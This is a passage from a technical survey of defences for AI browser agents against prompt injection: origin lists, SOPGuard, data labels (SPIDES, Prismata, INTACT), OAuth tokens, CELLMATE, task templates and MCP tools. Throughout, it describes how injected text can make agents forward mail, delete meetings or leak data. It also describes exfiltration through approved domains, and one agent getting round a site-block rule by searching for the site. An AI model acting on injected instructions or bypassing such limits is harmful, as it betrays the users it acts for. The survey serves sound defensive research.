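Unlike a rule inside the browser, these lists still apply if an agent that can run commands starts a program that bypasses the browser, because that program has to go through the proxy too. This is complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, provided the sandbox has no flaw. The limit can also reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut them by 84% in its own use, because commands that stayed within the limits no longer needed approval.

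Vardanyan wants the same for browser agents. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database, should be able to reach only Salesforce and the service that holds the records. For the travel task, the list of allowed services would contain the mailbox, the airline and the calendar. It would be much like Chrome's single list, except that the user would choose the entries instead of the gate. A user who doesn't yet know which airline flies to Lisbon can't write the list.

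### The same attacks under each design

The table compares Chrome's full design, SOPGuard and separate agents on attacks that might come from the stranger's email during the travel task. The outcomes are inferred from how the designs work, since nobody has tested this example.

| What the email tells the agent to do | Agent Origin Sets, with both lists | SOPGuard | One agent for each origin |
|---|---|---|---|
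| Type a reset code into the stranger's page | Fails unless the gate admits the page | Prompts the user | Fails, since the mail agent can't open another origin |
| Put the stranger's address in the airline account | The lists allow it, but another layer may stop it | Prompts the user, since the address came from the mailbox | Fails if the messages have fixed fields |
| Forward private mail to the stranger | Fails if the mailbox is read-only | Passes without a prompt | Works if the mail agent may send |
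| Delete all her meetings | The lists allow it, but another layer may stop it | Passes, since the agent writes no text | Fails, since the calendar agent never sees the email |

SOPGuard misses the last two attacks because it compares origins only when text is about to enter a page, and a click that deletes a meeting contains no text. For the same reason, the check as described would miss an agent that picks travel dates by clicking on a calendar, or one that reveals a secret by choosing which help page to open, as in AgentTell. A browser could combine the designs, using lists of origins to restrict what the agent can reach and labels to restrict what it can move between those origins.

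### Tasks that need several origins

Google's own examples of auto browse tasks involve multiple origins. A recruiter's agent reads profiles on networking sites and creates candidate files in a hiring system. A finance team's agent collects invoices from several billing sites, and a family's agent compares airlines and hotels. Limits on which origins an agent can use have to allow such tasks, and allowing them weakens the limits.

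Chrome's lists let the agent carry data from any origin it can read to any other origin where it can write. If it can read *r* origins and write to *w* of them, there are *w* × (*r* − 1) possible flows. The travel task has three readable origins, two of them writable, so it allows four flows but needs only three. The unnecessary one goes from the calendar to the airline, and an injected instruction could make the agent type meeting notes into the airline's feedback form. A trip-planning task with ten writable sites allows 90 flows and probably needs only a few. Each added site is also another place where a stranger may have left an instruction.

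SOPGuard has the opposite problem. It doesn't widen the agent's authority, so it asks the user about every necessary flow. The travel task would trigger at least two prompts, one at the airline and one at the calendar, and possibly one for each field the agent fills in, all for harmless transfers. The record of browser permission prompts suggests that a user who approves dozens of harmless transfers is likely to approve a harmful one too.

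Even a wide list excludes most of what the user is logged in to. A trip-planning agent with ten sites can't reach her bank or medical records, whereas the unrestricted agents in the SOPBench tests could use whatever the user was logged in to. This is a good defense of the lists for tasks that don't involve the most valuable accounts. It is weaker for the travel task, because one of the three origins is the mailbox, which can give access to many others.

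Prompts would be less of a burden if the user could approve the flows once, when she makes the request. She might let the agent send dates from the mailbox to the airline and flight details to the calendar, and nothing else. That would match her request better than a list of sites, but the permission would then be tied to the task, with origins as part of its description.

### Several parties inside one origin

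An origin can hold one person's private data and another person's writing. Google Docs and Google Forms both use `https://docs.google.com`, so a user's private document has the same origin as a stranger's questionnaire. Because the origins match, SOPGuard would let the agent type the document's contents into the form without asking. SOPGuard did stop the leaks to Google Forms in SOPBench, but the private data in those tests came from other sites. The same gap exists on any service where people both keep private messages and post in public.

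The web has always had this problem, and site owners can reduce it by moving strangers' content to another origin. They have little reason to do so for forms, because an ordinary form can't read the user's documents. But an agent that reads the form's questions may follow them as instructions. The browser could instead check before particular actions. Chrome's agent tries to pause before it sends a message or makes a purchase, whichever origin it is on. This would help with forwarded mail, though it depends on recognizing such actions on every site.

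A browser might also be able to limit an agent to part of an origin. Such limits failed for scripts because any page can put code into another page of the same origin. An agent that can only click and type can't do that, so the browser could let it read messages but not open the account settings. This would work less well on sites that run as a single page, where one address covers every function, and it would fail for an agent that can insert JavaScript, as Claude for Chrome could in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

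Hiding frames doesn't remove all third-party content either. If an advertising script writes text directly into the airline's page, the agent receives that text as the airline's own. Iqbal's measurements suggest this is common. Reviews and comments also count as the site's content, and their authors don't need a script to add them.

Labels still help when it is unclear who wrote a page's text, because SOPGuard checks where data came from and where it is going. An instruction hidden in an airline's reviews could make the agent fetch a reset code from the mailbox, but SOPGuard would still detect the code's label when the agent tried to write the code on the airline's page. The label can't stop an instruction that affects only the airline's site, such as one to choose the most expensive ticket.

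### Allowed domains as exits

Vardanyan claims that a strict domain list stops an agent from sending data to third parties, whatever instructions it encounters. This is true only if no third party can receive data at the allowed domains. The list limits which servers the agent can contact, but a popular server has millions of customers, any of whom may be the attacker.

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an agent can leak data even when it connects only to approved domains. By default, the environment in which Claude runs code could connect to package libraries and Anthropic's own API. Rehberger planted instructions that made Claude save a user's data to a file and upload it to Anthropic with an attacker's access key, which put the file in the attacker's account. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation of the same danger with broad domains such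 as `github.com`, where anyone can create a project and receive data in it. Limiting the agent to requests that fetch data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a request's address can contain a secret.

A narrower list of allowed domains helps if the task allows one. A coding agent that needs a single package library doesn't need access to all of GitHub, and an organization can run its own copy of the library so that no outsider receives the requests. The proxy can also check more than the domain. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox and has a proxy verify each operation, so that the agent can upload code only to the branch it is working on. This requires a proxy that can interpret GitHub requests, and someone has to build that capability for each service.

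## Labels on data and page elements as the limit

An origin identifies the server that sent a page, which is often not enough information to protect the page's contents. A webmail server sends its own buttons, a message from the user's colleague and a message from a stranger, all from `https://mail.example`. An agent's software can treat these differently only if each piece has a label that records who may read it and whether its author is trusted. Several research groups built agents that use such labels in 2026, and they differ mainly on who should supply the labels.

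### Information-flow control

The approach is older than the web. An ordinary access check decides whether a program may open a file, but does not control what the program then does with the contents. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed controlling where the contents go. Her model gives every file, variable and user a security class and sets rules for how information may move between classes. In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. If a program combines medical and financial data, the result may go only into files cleared for both.

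In Denning's notation, A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of any result computed from both. Two requirements do most of the work:

- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could move data in two permitted steps that it may not move in one.
- A ⊕ B → C holds exactly when A → C and B → C. A result may therefore go only where all of its inputs may go.

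With the first requirement in place, a system can check each operation separately, because any sequence of permitted operations is also safe.

Information can also flow through a decision. Suppose *b* starts at 1 and a program sets it to 0 only if *a* is 0. Anyone who then reads *b* learns whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. An agent causes one when it opens an airline's help page for pregnant travellers because of something in the user's mail. Labels therefore have to cover the agent's choices as well as the text it types.

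Denning's examples concern secrets. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, deals with integrity, or whether unreliable information can corrupt something reliable. Under the rule now named after him, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and an untrusted program may not change more trusted data.

Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Secrets may flow only towards more secret classes, while reliable data may flow only towards less reliable ones. Ray (2018), in lecture notes for a Colorado State University course, notes that a single label used for both would therefore let nothing move between classes. The two properties also vary independently. A stranger's email is private but untrustworthy, while an airline's published timetable is public and reliable. If an agent combines the email with the timetable, the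 result is only as trustworthy as the email, and only people who may read the email may read it.

### Hiding text that the agent doesn't need

Applied strictly, Biba's rule would stop an agent at the first page with a stranger's comment on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the comment. The site's owner marks the parts of a page that contain reviews, advertisements and other text the owner can't vouch for. The agent's software replaces each marked part with a placeholder, such as "user comment", before the agent sees the page.

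If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model, a separate language model that can read the hidden text but can't act. The agent also chooses the form of the answer, which may be yes or no, a number, a date or one item from a list. If the agent asks for a date, an attacker can't use the answer to pass on an instruction hidden in a comment, such as to log in at `evil.example`.

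On ten test sites and a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, agents with this protection did nearly as well as unprotected ones. On the test sites, the typical task cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much, though about 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the placeholders removed clutter. When a question needed a free-text answer, such as which feature a GitLab user was requesting, the quarantined model could return text if the user approved it.

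A restricted answer can still be false. A stranger's message could make the quarantined model return the wrong date or attribute the stranger's message to the colleague. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

### SPIDES

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, an October paper, add labels for secrecy and track both kinds of label through the agent's work. They argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents would be neither sufficient nor necessary. Two of their cases, each with 25 runs, support this:

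- An agent checks a deal site's discount on a speaker against the regular price on a shopping search engine. It has to carry the product's name from one origin to the other. SOPGuard, which asks the user about text that crosses origins, interrupted every run. SPIDES interrupted four.
- A direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same network. SOPGuard never asked, and the attack succeeded every time. SPIDES blocked it every time.

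SPIDES depends on both the user and the sites' operators. The user lists the origins whose operators she trusts, and SPIDES assumes that she has accounts only there. The operators of those sites add two attributes to page elements. One gives the element's integrity, and the other names its permitted readers, who can be the user and particular origins. An element without attributes takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If no labelled element contains it, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. SPIDES treats everything from an unlisted origin as untrusted and public, whatever labels the page contains.

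The software also keeps a label for the agent's context, which starts out trusted and public:

1. When a page arrives, SPIDES hides each element that would make the context less trusted or narrow its readers. The agent sees a numbered variable instead.
2. The agent can use a variable without seeing its value, for example by typing it into a field.
3. The agent can ask a quarantined model about hidden text. The answer becomes another variable, which the agent may report to the user or reveal to itself but may not type directly into a page.
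4. If the agent reveals a variable, the context takes on the stricter label and keeps it.

Before the agent acts, SPIDES applies one or both of two rules. The trusted-action rule requires the context and everything the agent enters to be trusted. The permitted-flow rule requires the receiving origin to be allowed to read the context and every variable in the action.

A click, page visit or form submission on a listed origin might use the user's account, so it must pass the trusted-action rule. Typing without submitting, and anything the agent does on an unlisted origin, can only send data, so passing either rule is enough. If an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks the agent from running its own code.

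Letting the agent send data when either rule is met gives the user more control than CORS does, because the agent may send the data to recipients outside the operator's list of readers to carry out the user's request, provided no untrusted text has influenced the agent.

### The travel task in labels

Suppose the user has listed the mail service, the airline and the calendar, and the mail service labels all messages as untrusted. The labels in the travel task would then be:

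| Item | Trusted? | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Everyone |
| The colleague's message, including the dates | No | user, mail.example |
| The booking reference | Yes | user, airline.example |
| A calendar entry with the conference's name and the reference | No | user |

The last row combines two items. The result is untrusted because one of the items is, and only the user may read it because the user is the only reader in both {user, mail.example} and {user, airline.example}.

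If the webmail page displays the dates in their own element, as it might for an invitation, the agent can type them into the airline's form as a variable. The trusted-action rule fails because the dates are untrusted, and the permitted-flow rule fails because the airline is not among their permitted readers, so SPIDES asks the user for approval. After she approves, the agent's context is still trusted, so the agent can search for flights and pay without another request. It can also copy the reference into the calendar, because both the reference and the context are trusted. SPIDES needs one approval for the whole task, or two if the calendar entry includes the conference's name, while SOPGuard would need at least two in either case.

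The task takes much more work if the colleague wrote the dates in the middle of a paragraph. The quarantined model can find them, but the agent has to reveal that model's answer before it can type the dates. The context is then untrusted for the rest of the task, so every click on the airline's and calendar's sites fails the trusted-action rule. Choosing a flight, paying, opening the calendar and saving the entry would each need approval.

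The mail service could avoid this by labelling authenticated messages from colleagues as trusted. But if a colleague forwarded a stranger's text, the agent would treat that text as trusted.

The same strictness protects the user from the stranger's email. The agent sees the instruction to delete her meetings only if it reveals the message, and its first click on "delete" then triggers a request, whereas SOPGuard would allow the click.

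### Results on MicroNet

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to cross origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to leak private data and half to cause an unauthorized action. The hostile content comes from an attacker's own site, users' posts or a third party's frame.

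In 50 of the attacks, the content contained instructions. The researchers assumed that the model always obeys them, so when the instructions reached the agent's model, the test software replaced its response with the attacker's chosen actions. In the other six, the attacker supplied false data, and the researchers used the models' real responses. The table shows the range across five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The completion rates are averages over both types of task.

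| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58–96% | about 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | about 58–93% |
| Untrusted content masking | 4.6–6.8% | about 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some responses when the model saw login details or phishing messages, which SPIDES hid from it. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES completed about 86% of tasks, compared with 91% for the unprotected agent. It also roughly doubled the cost of the models.

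The zero mainly confirms that the software works as intended, since the design should produce it if the labels are correct and the user never approves an attack. SOPGuard's rates show how many attacks avoid a check that covers only text crossing between origins. They don't predict how often theft would occur, because real models resist some attacks.

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, against 0.22 for SOPGuard. When enough approval requests were added to give all the defences the same guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking on every model, with up to eight requests allowed per task. This is a fair comparison of the designs, but SPIDES users would still face about eight times as many requests as users of SOPGuard in its normal form. The tests also assume that users recognize every unsafe request, and the record of browser prompts suggests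 that real users would not.

MicroNet probably also makes SPIDES look better than it is, because the same team built the sites, wrote the labels and chose the attacks, so every trusted site has labels that fit the method. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the first version of the sites, which the researchers say they then refined several dozen times. The GitLab tests of content masking used software that many companies run, but there too the researchers supplied the labels by hand.

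### Whether operators will label their pages

Website operators have been slow to adopt Content Security Policy, and many of those who use it still allow inline scripts. Iqbal cites this as a reason not to depend on operators for labels.

Supporters of labels reply that labeling a site takes little work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors (patterns that pick out page elements) per site for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. They also cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so a few thousand operators could cover much of what people do online. OpenAI had already asked site owners to add accessibility tags so that Atlas could use their pages more reliably. Labels are also safer to try than Content Security Policy, because a mistaken label affects only visitors who use an agent, while a mistaken policy can break the site for everyone.

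SPIDES requires more work from operators than masking does, because they must also specify who may read private data. A bigger problem is that, on a listed site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted when neither it nor any element containing it has a label. If an advertising script writes text into the airline's page, and the airline has not labelled the area around it, SPIDES would treat the advertisement as the airline's own text. The airline may not know in advance what such scripts will write.

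Using origins as readers also fails to distinguish between accounts on the same site. SPIDES can record that `https://docs.google.com` may read a private document, but not that only the user's account there may read it. In the social-network case, the permitted-flow rule let the agent type the private address into the public profile because both belong to one origin. The trusted-action rule stopped the attack at the "Save changes" button. A document editor that saves text as the user types has no such button, so an agent with an untrusted context could probably copy a private document into one that a stranger can read. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may miss leaks within an origin, and they assume that typing alone has no serious effect.

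### Labels inferred from page structure

A model could write the labels if operators don't, but an attacker might then try to mislead that model. Nikolić and colleagues tested a version in which software first removes all the text from a page, so the model receives only the structure, including names that developers gave to parts of the page, such as `post-content`. Measured against the researchers' own labels, the model missed none of the untrusted kinds of element on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Booking.com was difficult because most of its names are strings such as `ss133neaa`. According to Iqbal, a single wrongly labelled element raised the success rate of attacks on the masking design from 0% to 6%.

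*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) limits what can influence each labelling decision. Every button on a page sits inside a container, which usually sits inside a larger one, up to the page as a whole. For each button, a model receives the user's task and this chain of containers, and decides whether the task needs the button. Suppose a user wants to order a bow tie, and a hostile review tells her agent to reset her password. The review is not in the chain of containers around the account settings, so it cannot influence the decision to disable them.

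When the chain itself contains untrusted text, Prismata uses a version of Biba's rule. A model labels the chain from the top down, reading each element only after fixing the label of the one above. No element can be more trusted than its container. A heading such as "Reviews" therefore lowers the label of everything in that section before the model reads any of it. Ordinary code then removes content the task doesn't need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only.

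In tests with three kinds of deceptive pop-up on copies of shopping, forum and other sites, Prismata reduced the average success rate of attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent completed 23.0% of its tasks under attack, compared with 4.5% without Prismata. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the completion rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Because the agent fails most of its tasks anyway, this is a weak test of how often the restrictions get in the way. Pop-ups are also fairly easy to defend against, because they are separate from the controls that most tasks need. Villa and colleagues tried attacks from another benchmark, WASP, but only one of 42 complete attacks worked even without Prismata.

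The security argument depends on how often developers' markup includes a warning sign before untrusted text begins. In a sample of 5,664 pages, Villa and colleagues found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% contained something clickable or fillable, and all but 94 of those had an earlier sign, such as a heading. Language models identified both the untrusted content and the signs, so the estimate is subject to some of the same uncertainty it is meant to measure.

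Villa and colleagues also compared the models' labels with a security expert's on 20 pages. The expert would also have let through at least 93% of the elements that each model let through. These pages contained no attacks. They concede that a model with a high average could still mislabel the one element an attacker needs.

### Recording who wrote each element

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, also from October, wraps the browser functions that scripts use to create or change elements, and records which script made each call as the page loads. With it, he found that browsers credit 58.7% of third-party elements to the host site. Browsers' standard records were even less accurate for the elements that matter most to an agent, missing about 90% of the third-party elements that accept text and 92% of those that submit forms.

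INTACT also changes how the agent reads a page:

1. It divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and a model chooses the chunk where it can best do the task.
2. The model goes through the elements of that chunk one at a time. It sees the user's request, the element and a list of the operations it has already chosen, without the text of other elements.
3. For each element, it decides whether to click, type, select an option or do nothing.
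4. Ordinary code carries out the step if that kind of element allows it. If a third party created or changed the element, the code asks the user first.

An instruction in an advertisement to cancel the user's booking can therefore affect only what the agent does with that advertisement. The model may output a click on the text, but the code blocks it because plain text has no click action.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real pages, adding one attack to each and instructing the model to behave like a hijacked agent. With a conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks got into the plan. With INTACT, 12.8% did, and each would have reached the user only as a request for consent. Most of these involved a "Continue" button in the attacker's own form, which looked like the next step when the model saw it alone. On the ordinary versions of the pages, 979 of the 1,091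 tasks would have needed no consent.

Reading one element at a time makes the agent somewhat less capable. A model compared INTACT's plans with conventional ones and, on 40 tasks (3.7%), judged only the conventional plan suitable. That figure is probably too low, because the same model had made the plans, it couldn't decide on about a third of them, and nobody carried them out. The model also rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the decisions in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but he has not built that version.

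The travel task would suffer more than these averages suggest. INTACT can't compare prices in different elements, so it couldn't choose the cheapest flight. It also wouldn't have the colleague's dates when deciding what to do with the airline's date field, unless the user put them in her request.

INTACT's records also don't always show who wrote a page's text. It trusts whatever the site's own server sends, and the stranger's email comes from the mail server. The email's text could not influence the buttons around it, but INTACT would probably treat a link inside it as the mail service's own and follow it without asking. Operators can label messages and reviews correctly because they know which text their users wrote. INTACT's records would be more useful for elements that other companies' scripts add, which operators often can't label. Iqbal suggests that other defences could build on his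 records, but nobody has yet tested them together with operators' labels.

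## Tasks, tools and delegated tokens as the limit

Origins and labels limit an agent according to where content came from, so they work only if somebody identifies the source correctly. A limit can instead depend on the permissions the user has delegated, the task she has given the agent, or the tool the agent is calling. These limits don't require knowing who wrote each sentence on a page, but a stranger's text can still affect what the agent does within them.

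### From shared passwords to tokens

Like AI agents, budgeting apps act for one person at several companies, so they faced a version of the same problem years ago. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), customers gave their online banking passwords to the apps' operators or to data aggregators, which collect account data for many apps. These companies logged in as the customer and copied the data they needed from the bank's pages, and sometimes more.

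*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks of customers sharing their passwords with outside companies. The company has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The customer can't set a time limit on that access, and can cut off one company only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any company exposes everything the password protects.

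OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a limited permission. If an agent's software needs the user's work calendar, the usual process is:

1. The software sends the user's browser to the calendar company's authorization server and states the scope it wants, such as permission to edit events.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request. The agent's software never receives her password.
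3. The authorization server sends the browser back with a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to each request, and the calendar's server checks the token's scope and lifetime before it responds.

She can later revoke this permission without affecting any others. Like CORS, OAuth lets data leave a service by consent, but the user takes part in the decision, and the permission doesn't depend on a web page's origin.

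OAuth has not fully replaced password sharing at banks. In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still described the practice as common when it issued a rule to move companies away from it. A federal court in Kentucky then barred the agency from enforcing the rule. By June 2026 the agency was rewriting it, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026*. An agentic browser that works in the user's logged-in session is much like password sharing, even if the agent never sees the password.

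### What a token doesn't record

Suppose the agent does the travel task with tokens that let it read mail, make bookings and edit calendar events, instead of using the user's logged-in sessions. This is clearly safer, because a stranger's email can't make the agent forward her messages with a read-only mail token, and the agent has no token for her bank. But the mail token covers the whole mailbox, and the calendar token lets the agent delete meetings as well as add them. The agent can also use the tokens for the user's next request, whatever it is, unless they have expired.

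*Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to what a scope describes. A scope permits a kind of action, such as editing events, but a task calls for particular actions, such as adding one event on 3 June. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of `files.read`, a scope that does not specify why the agent is reading, which documents are relevant, who may receive them or when the task ends. The paper calls the result "authority drift", in which the permission an agent can use becomes broader, longer-lived or harder to trace than the one the user granted.

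Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, with no further proof of identity or intent. The calendar's server receives the same valid token whether the agent is following the user's request or instructions in a stranger's email, just as a bank receives a valid cookie with a forged request. Tokens resemble the capabilities that the web's critics wanted, but Hardy's solution also requires whoever names an object to supply the permission to use it. A stranger can name the meeting to delete in an email while the agent supplies the permission, so the agent is still a confused deputy.

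Recording who is acting is also hard. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth pushes developers to either let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent appear to be the user, or give it a broad, permanent key. One remedy is a token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate work to other agents.

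Extensions to OAuth can make tokens much narrower. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions resource indicators, which tie a token to one server, and Rich Authorization Requests, which describe a permission in structured detail. An airline could in principle issue a token for one ticket to Lisbon under 400 euros, but someone has to write those details for every request. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes research systems that choose a token's scopes by comparing their meaning with the task. The difficulty then is interpreting what the user asked for.

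### A policy made from the request

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that derives a policy from the user's request and blocks actions the policy doesn't allow. Rules for browser agents are hard to write because the agents act through clicks and key presses, and a click at the same point on the screen may open a message on one page and delete it on another. Forbidding the agent to open a site by its address doesn't work well either. In an early experiment, an agent got around such a rule by searching for the site and clicking the result.

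CELLMATE therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to servers. However an agent finds its way to the button, adding a login key to a GitLab account produces a POST request to one particular address. The system works as follows:

1. Each site publishes an agent sitemap, which gives a meaning to its important requests, such as "place order". The site's developers, or others whom the user trusts, write policies that allow or forbid these actions. A policy can include a condition, such as a maximum price.
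2. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and lists the sites that the task needs.
3. For each site, the model picks the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in any conditions.
4. The user sees the chosen policies in a dialog and can change them.
5. The extension checks each request from the agent's browser session against the policies.

The model that chooses the policies reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a hostile page can't influence its choice. Chrome's gate for Agent Origin Sets takes the same precaution, but CELLMATE can also distinguish between actions within a site.

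The travel task would fail at first because the request names no airline, and Meng and colleagues treat a request that doesn't name its sites as too vague and grant nothing. If the user names all three sites, the policies might let the agent read messages, buy a ticket for up to 400 euros and create events. The stranger's email then couldn't make the agent open the stranger's page, change the contact address, forward mail or delete meetings, as long as the sites' policies separate those actions from the permitted ones. The system can also count purchases, since a $50 limit per purchase would otherwise allow two at $49.

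#### How accurately models chose

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks for sites such as Amazon, Airbnb and GitHub. Two researchers had first determined the minimal set of policies for each task. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most accurate model.

| Kind of site | Tasks | Right policies | Tasks with conditions to fill in | Right policies and conditions |
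|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6–99.3% | 32 | 81.3–96.9% |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4–100% | 5 | 100% |
| Code hosting | 24 | 95.8–100% | 0 | |

The models sometimes granted too much permission and sometimes too little. In one case, the user wanted a sofa on her wish list, and the model permitted adding it to the shopping cart. The models also had to pick the sites. When a request named one to three sites, they picked exactly the right ones at least 93% of the time. When it named none, they occasionally guessed, for example choosing `sony.com` for a question about a Sony television on a shop's page.

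These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote the policies and revised the tasks to make them specific. Each policy test also involved only one site. If a model were right 97% of the time at each site independently, it would get all three sites in the travel task right about 91% of the time. The user can correct a policy in the dialog, but only if she notices that it is too broad.

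#### Hostile text inside an allowed request

The researchers tested CELLMATE's enforcement on two tasks, commenting on a GitLab issue and upvoting one. They ran 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent, trying for instance to delete projects or add an attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12, but each script needed an action that the policy did not allow.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that CELLMATE can't prevent misuse of allowed actions. An agent allowed to comment on an issue can put a secret in the comment. In the travel task, the stranger's email could make the agent choose a bad flight below the price limit, or copy private messages into the notes of an event that colleagues can see. CELLMATE doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced a request, so catching these cases would require a design that labels data. This risk is much smaller for an upvote, which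 carries almost no information, than for a free-text field.

The design also needs site owners to cooperate. Meng and colleagues compare writing a sitemap to writing ordinary developer documentation, and built a 51-entry one for GitLab by hand. Many owners may not bother, as with labels on page elements, though other trusted parties could write the maps. An action missing from a map gets only the browser's existing protection. The extension also can't yet interpret WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

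The extension keeps the policy fixed during a run unless the user changes it. If the colleague's email tells everyone to book through `https://congress-travel.example`, the agent has to stop, even if the instruction is legitimate. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* treats it as a separate decision whether an agent may use something it learned of only through an earlier, authorized step.

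### Task templates for company agents

Companies can define many tasks in advance because their agents repeat them. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a way to do this. It appears on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells network security services, and reports no measurements.

In this model, a person writes a template for each kind of task. When a run starts, the system grants only the access allowed by both the template and the authority of the person behind the run. The credential for that access expires when the task ends and works only with a key that the model never receives. Ordinary software checks each tool call and network connection, and nothing the agent reads can widen the grant.

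Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent has ten minutes to finish and may also open support cases with the processor. Once it has fetched the report, but before the model sees it, the system removes all access to the processor. Silverlock calls this one-way narrowing a "Trust Ratchet". If a ledger entry contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, the request fails. The summary can contain only a status and totals, with no free text.

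The travel task is harder because the agent has to contact the airline after it has read private mail. A company could still let the agent use a booking operation that accepts only dates, airports and a price. Employees go to conferences often enough to justify writing a template for the task, but nobody writes templates for someone who asks a personal agent for something different every day.

The model also assumes that each run acts under one person's authority. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel could use Alice's data to answer Bob's question. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet fully solve this problem.

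### Tool servers as principals

Some agents call tools instead of using web pages. A tool is a function with a name, such as `create_event`, and a description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools, and it makes the server a natural principal.

*Authorization* (2026), the July version of the Model Context Protocol's access rules, builds on OAuth. An agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and servers must neither accept nor pass on tokens meant for other servers. A malicious calendar server therefore can't use the token it receives to read the user's mail. The address that identifies a server may include a path, so two tool servers on one host can be separate principals, unlike two pages on one host. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the July version also reinforces that the software's own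 credentials are tied to the authorization server that issued them.

These protections have gaps. MCP makes authorization optional, and tool servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the agent's software take their credentials from that computer's environment instead. Silverlock points out that the rules set no limits for individual tools or their arguments. Permissions also tend to accumulate. When a call needs a further scope, the software asks for a new token that combines the earlier scopes with the new one, so an agent that began by reading the calendar can end up able to edit it until the token expires. Silverlock's ratchet instead reduces permissions over time.

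A larger problem is that the rules separate the servers but not their data inside the agent. In the travel task, the mail server can't call the calendar server, but it can return a stranger's message that leads the agent to call it. The research systems IsolateGPT (2024) and ACE (2025) address this by isolating an agent's apps in sandboxes, much like the design with a separate agent for each origin. According to *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), such systems assume that the list of tools can be trusted.

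### Tools that web pages offer

That assumption is risky on a web page, where several companies' scripts may run together. In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, a page's JavaScript registers tools that an agent can call. The airline's page could offer `search_flights` and `book_flight` so the agent wouldn't have to navigate forms. Google's Chrome for Developers (2026) lists travel booking among the uses and invites developers to a trial that began with Chrome 149.

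WebMCP keeps the origin as its boundary between pages. By default, other origins can't see a page's tools, and frames from other origins can't register any. A site can list other origins that may use a tool (Chrome for Developers, 2026), which resembles CORS. Developers can also mark tools that return outsiders' text, so that the agent treats the text with suspicion, and tools that have serious consequences, so that the browser asks the user first. These marks are only hints from the site, and a malicious site can leave them out.

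The boundary doesn't apply to the agent itself. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of Microsoft slides, assumes that agents inherit the user's identity and can see material from several websites. A tool's name or description can also contain an injected instruction, such as a demand for the user's location inside the name of a weather tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent developers to limit the agent to origins relevant to the task, which brings back the difficulties of Agent Origin Sets.

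#### Binding a tool to whoever registered it

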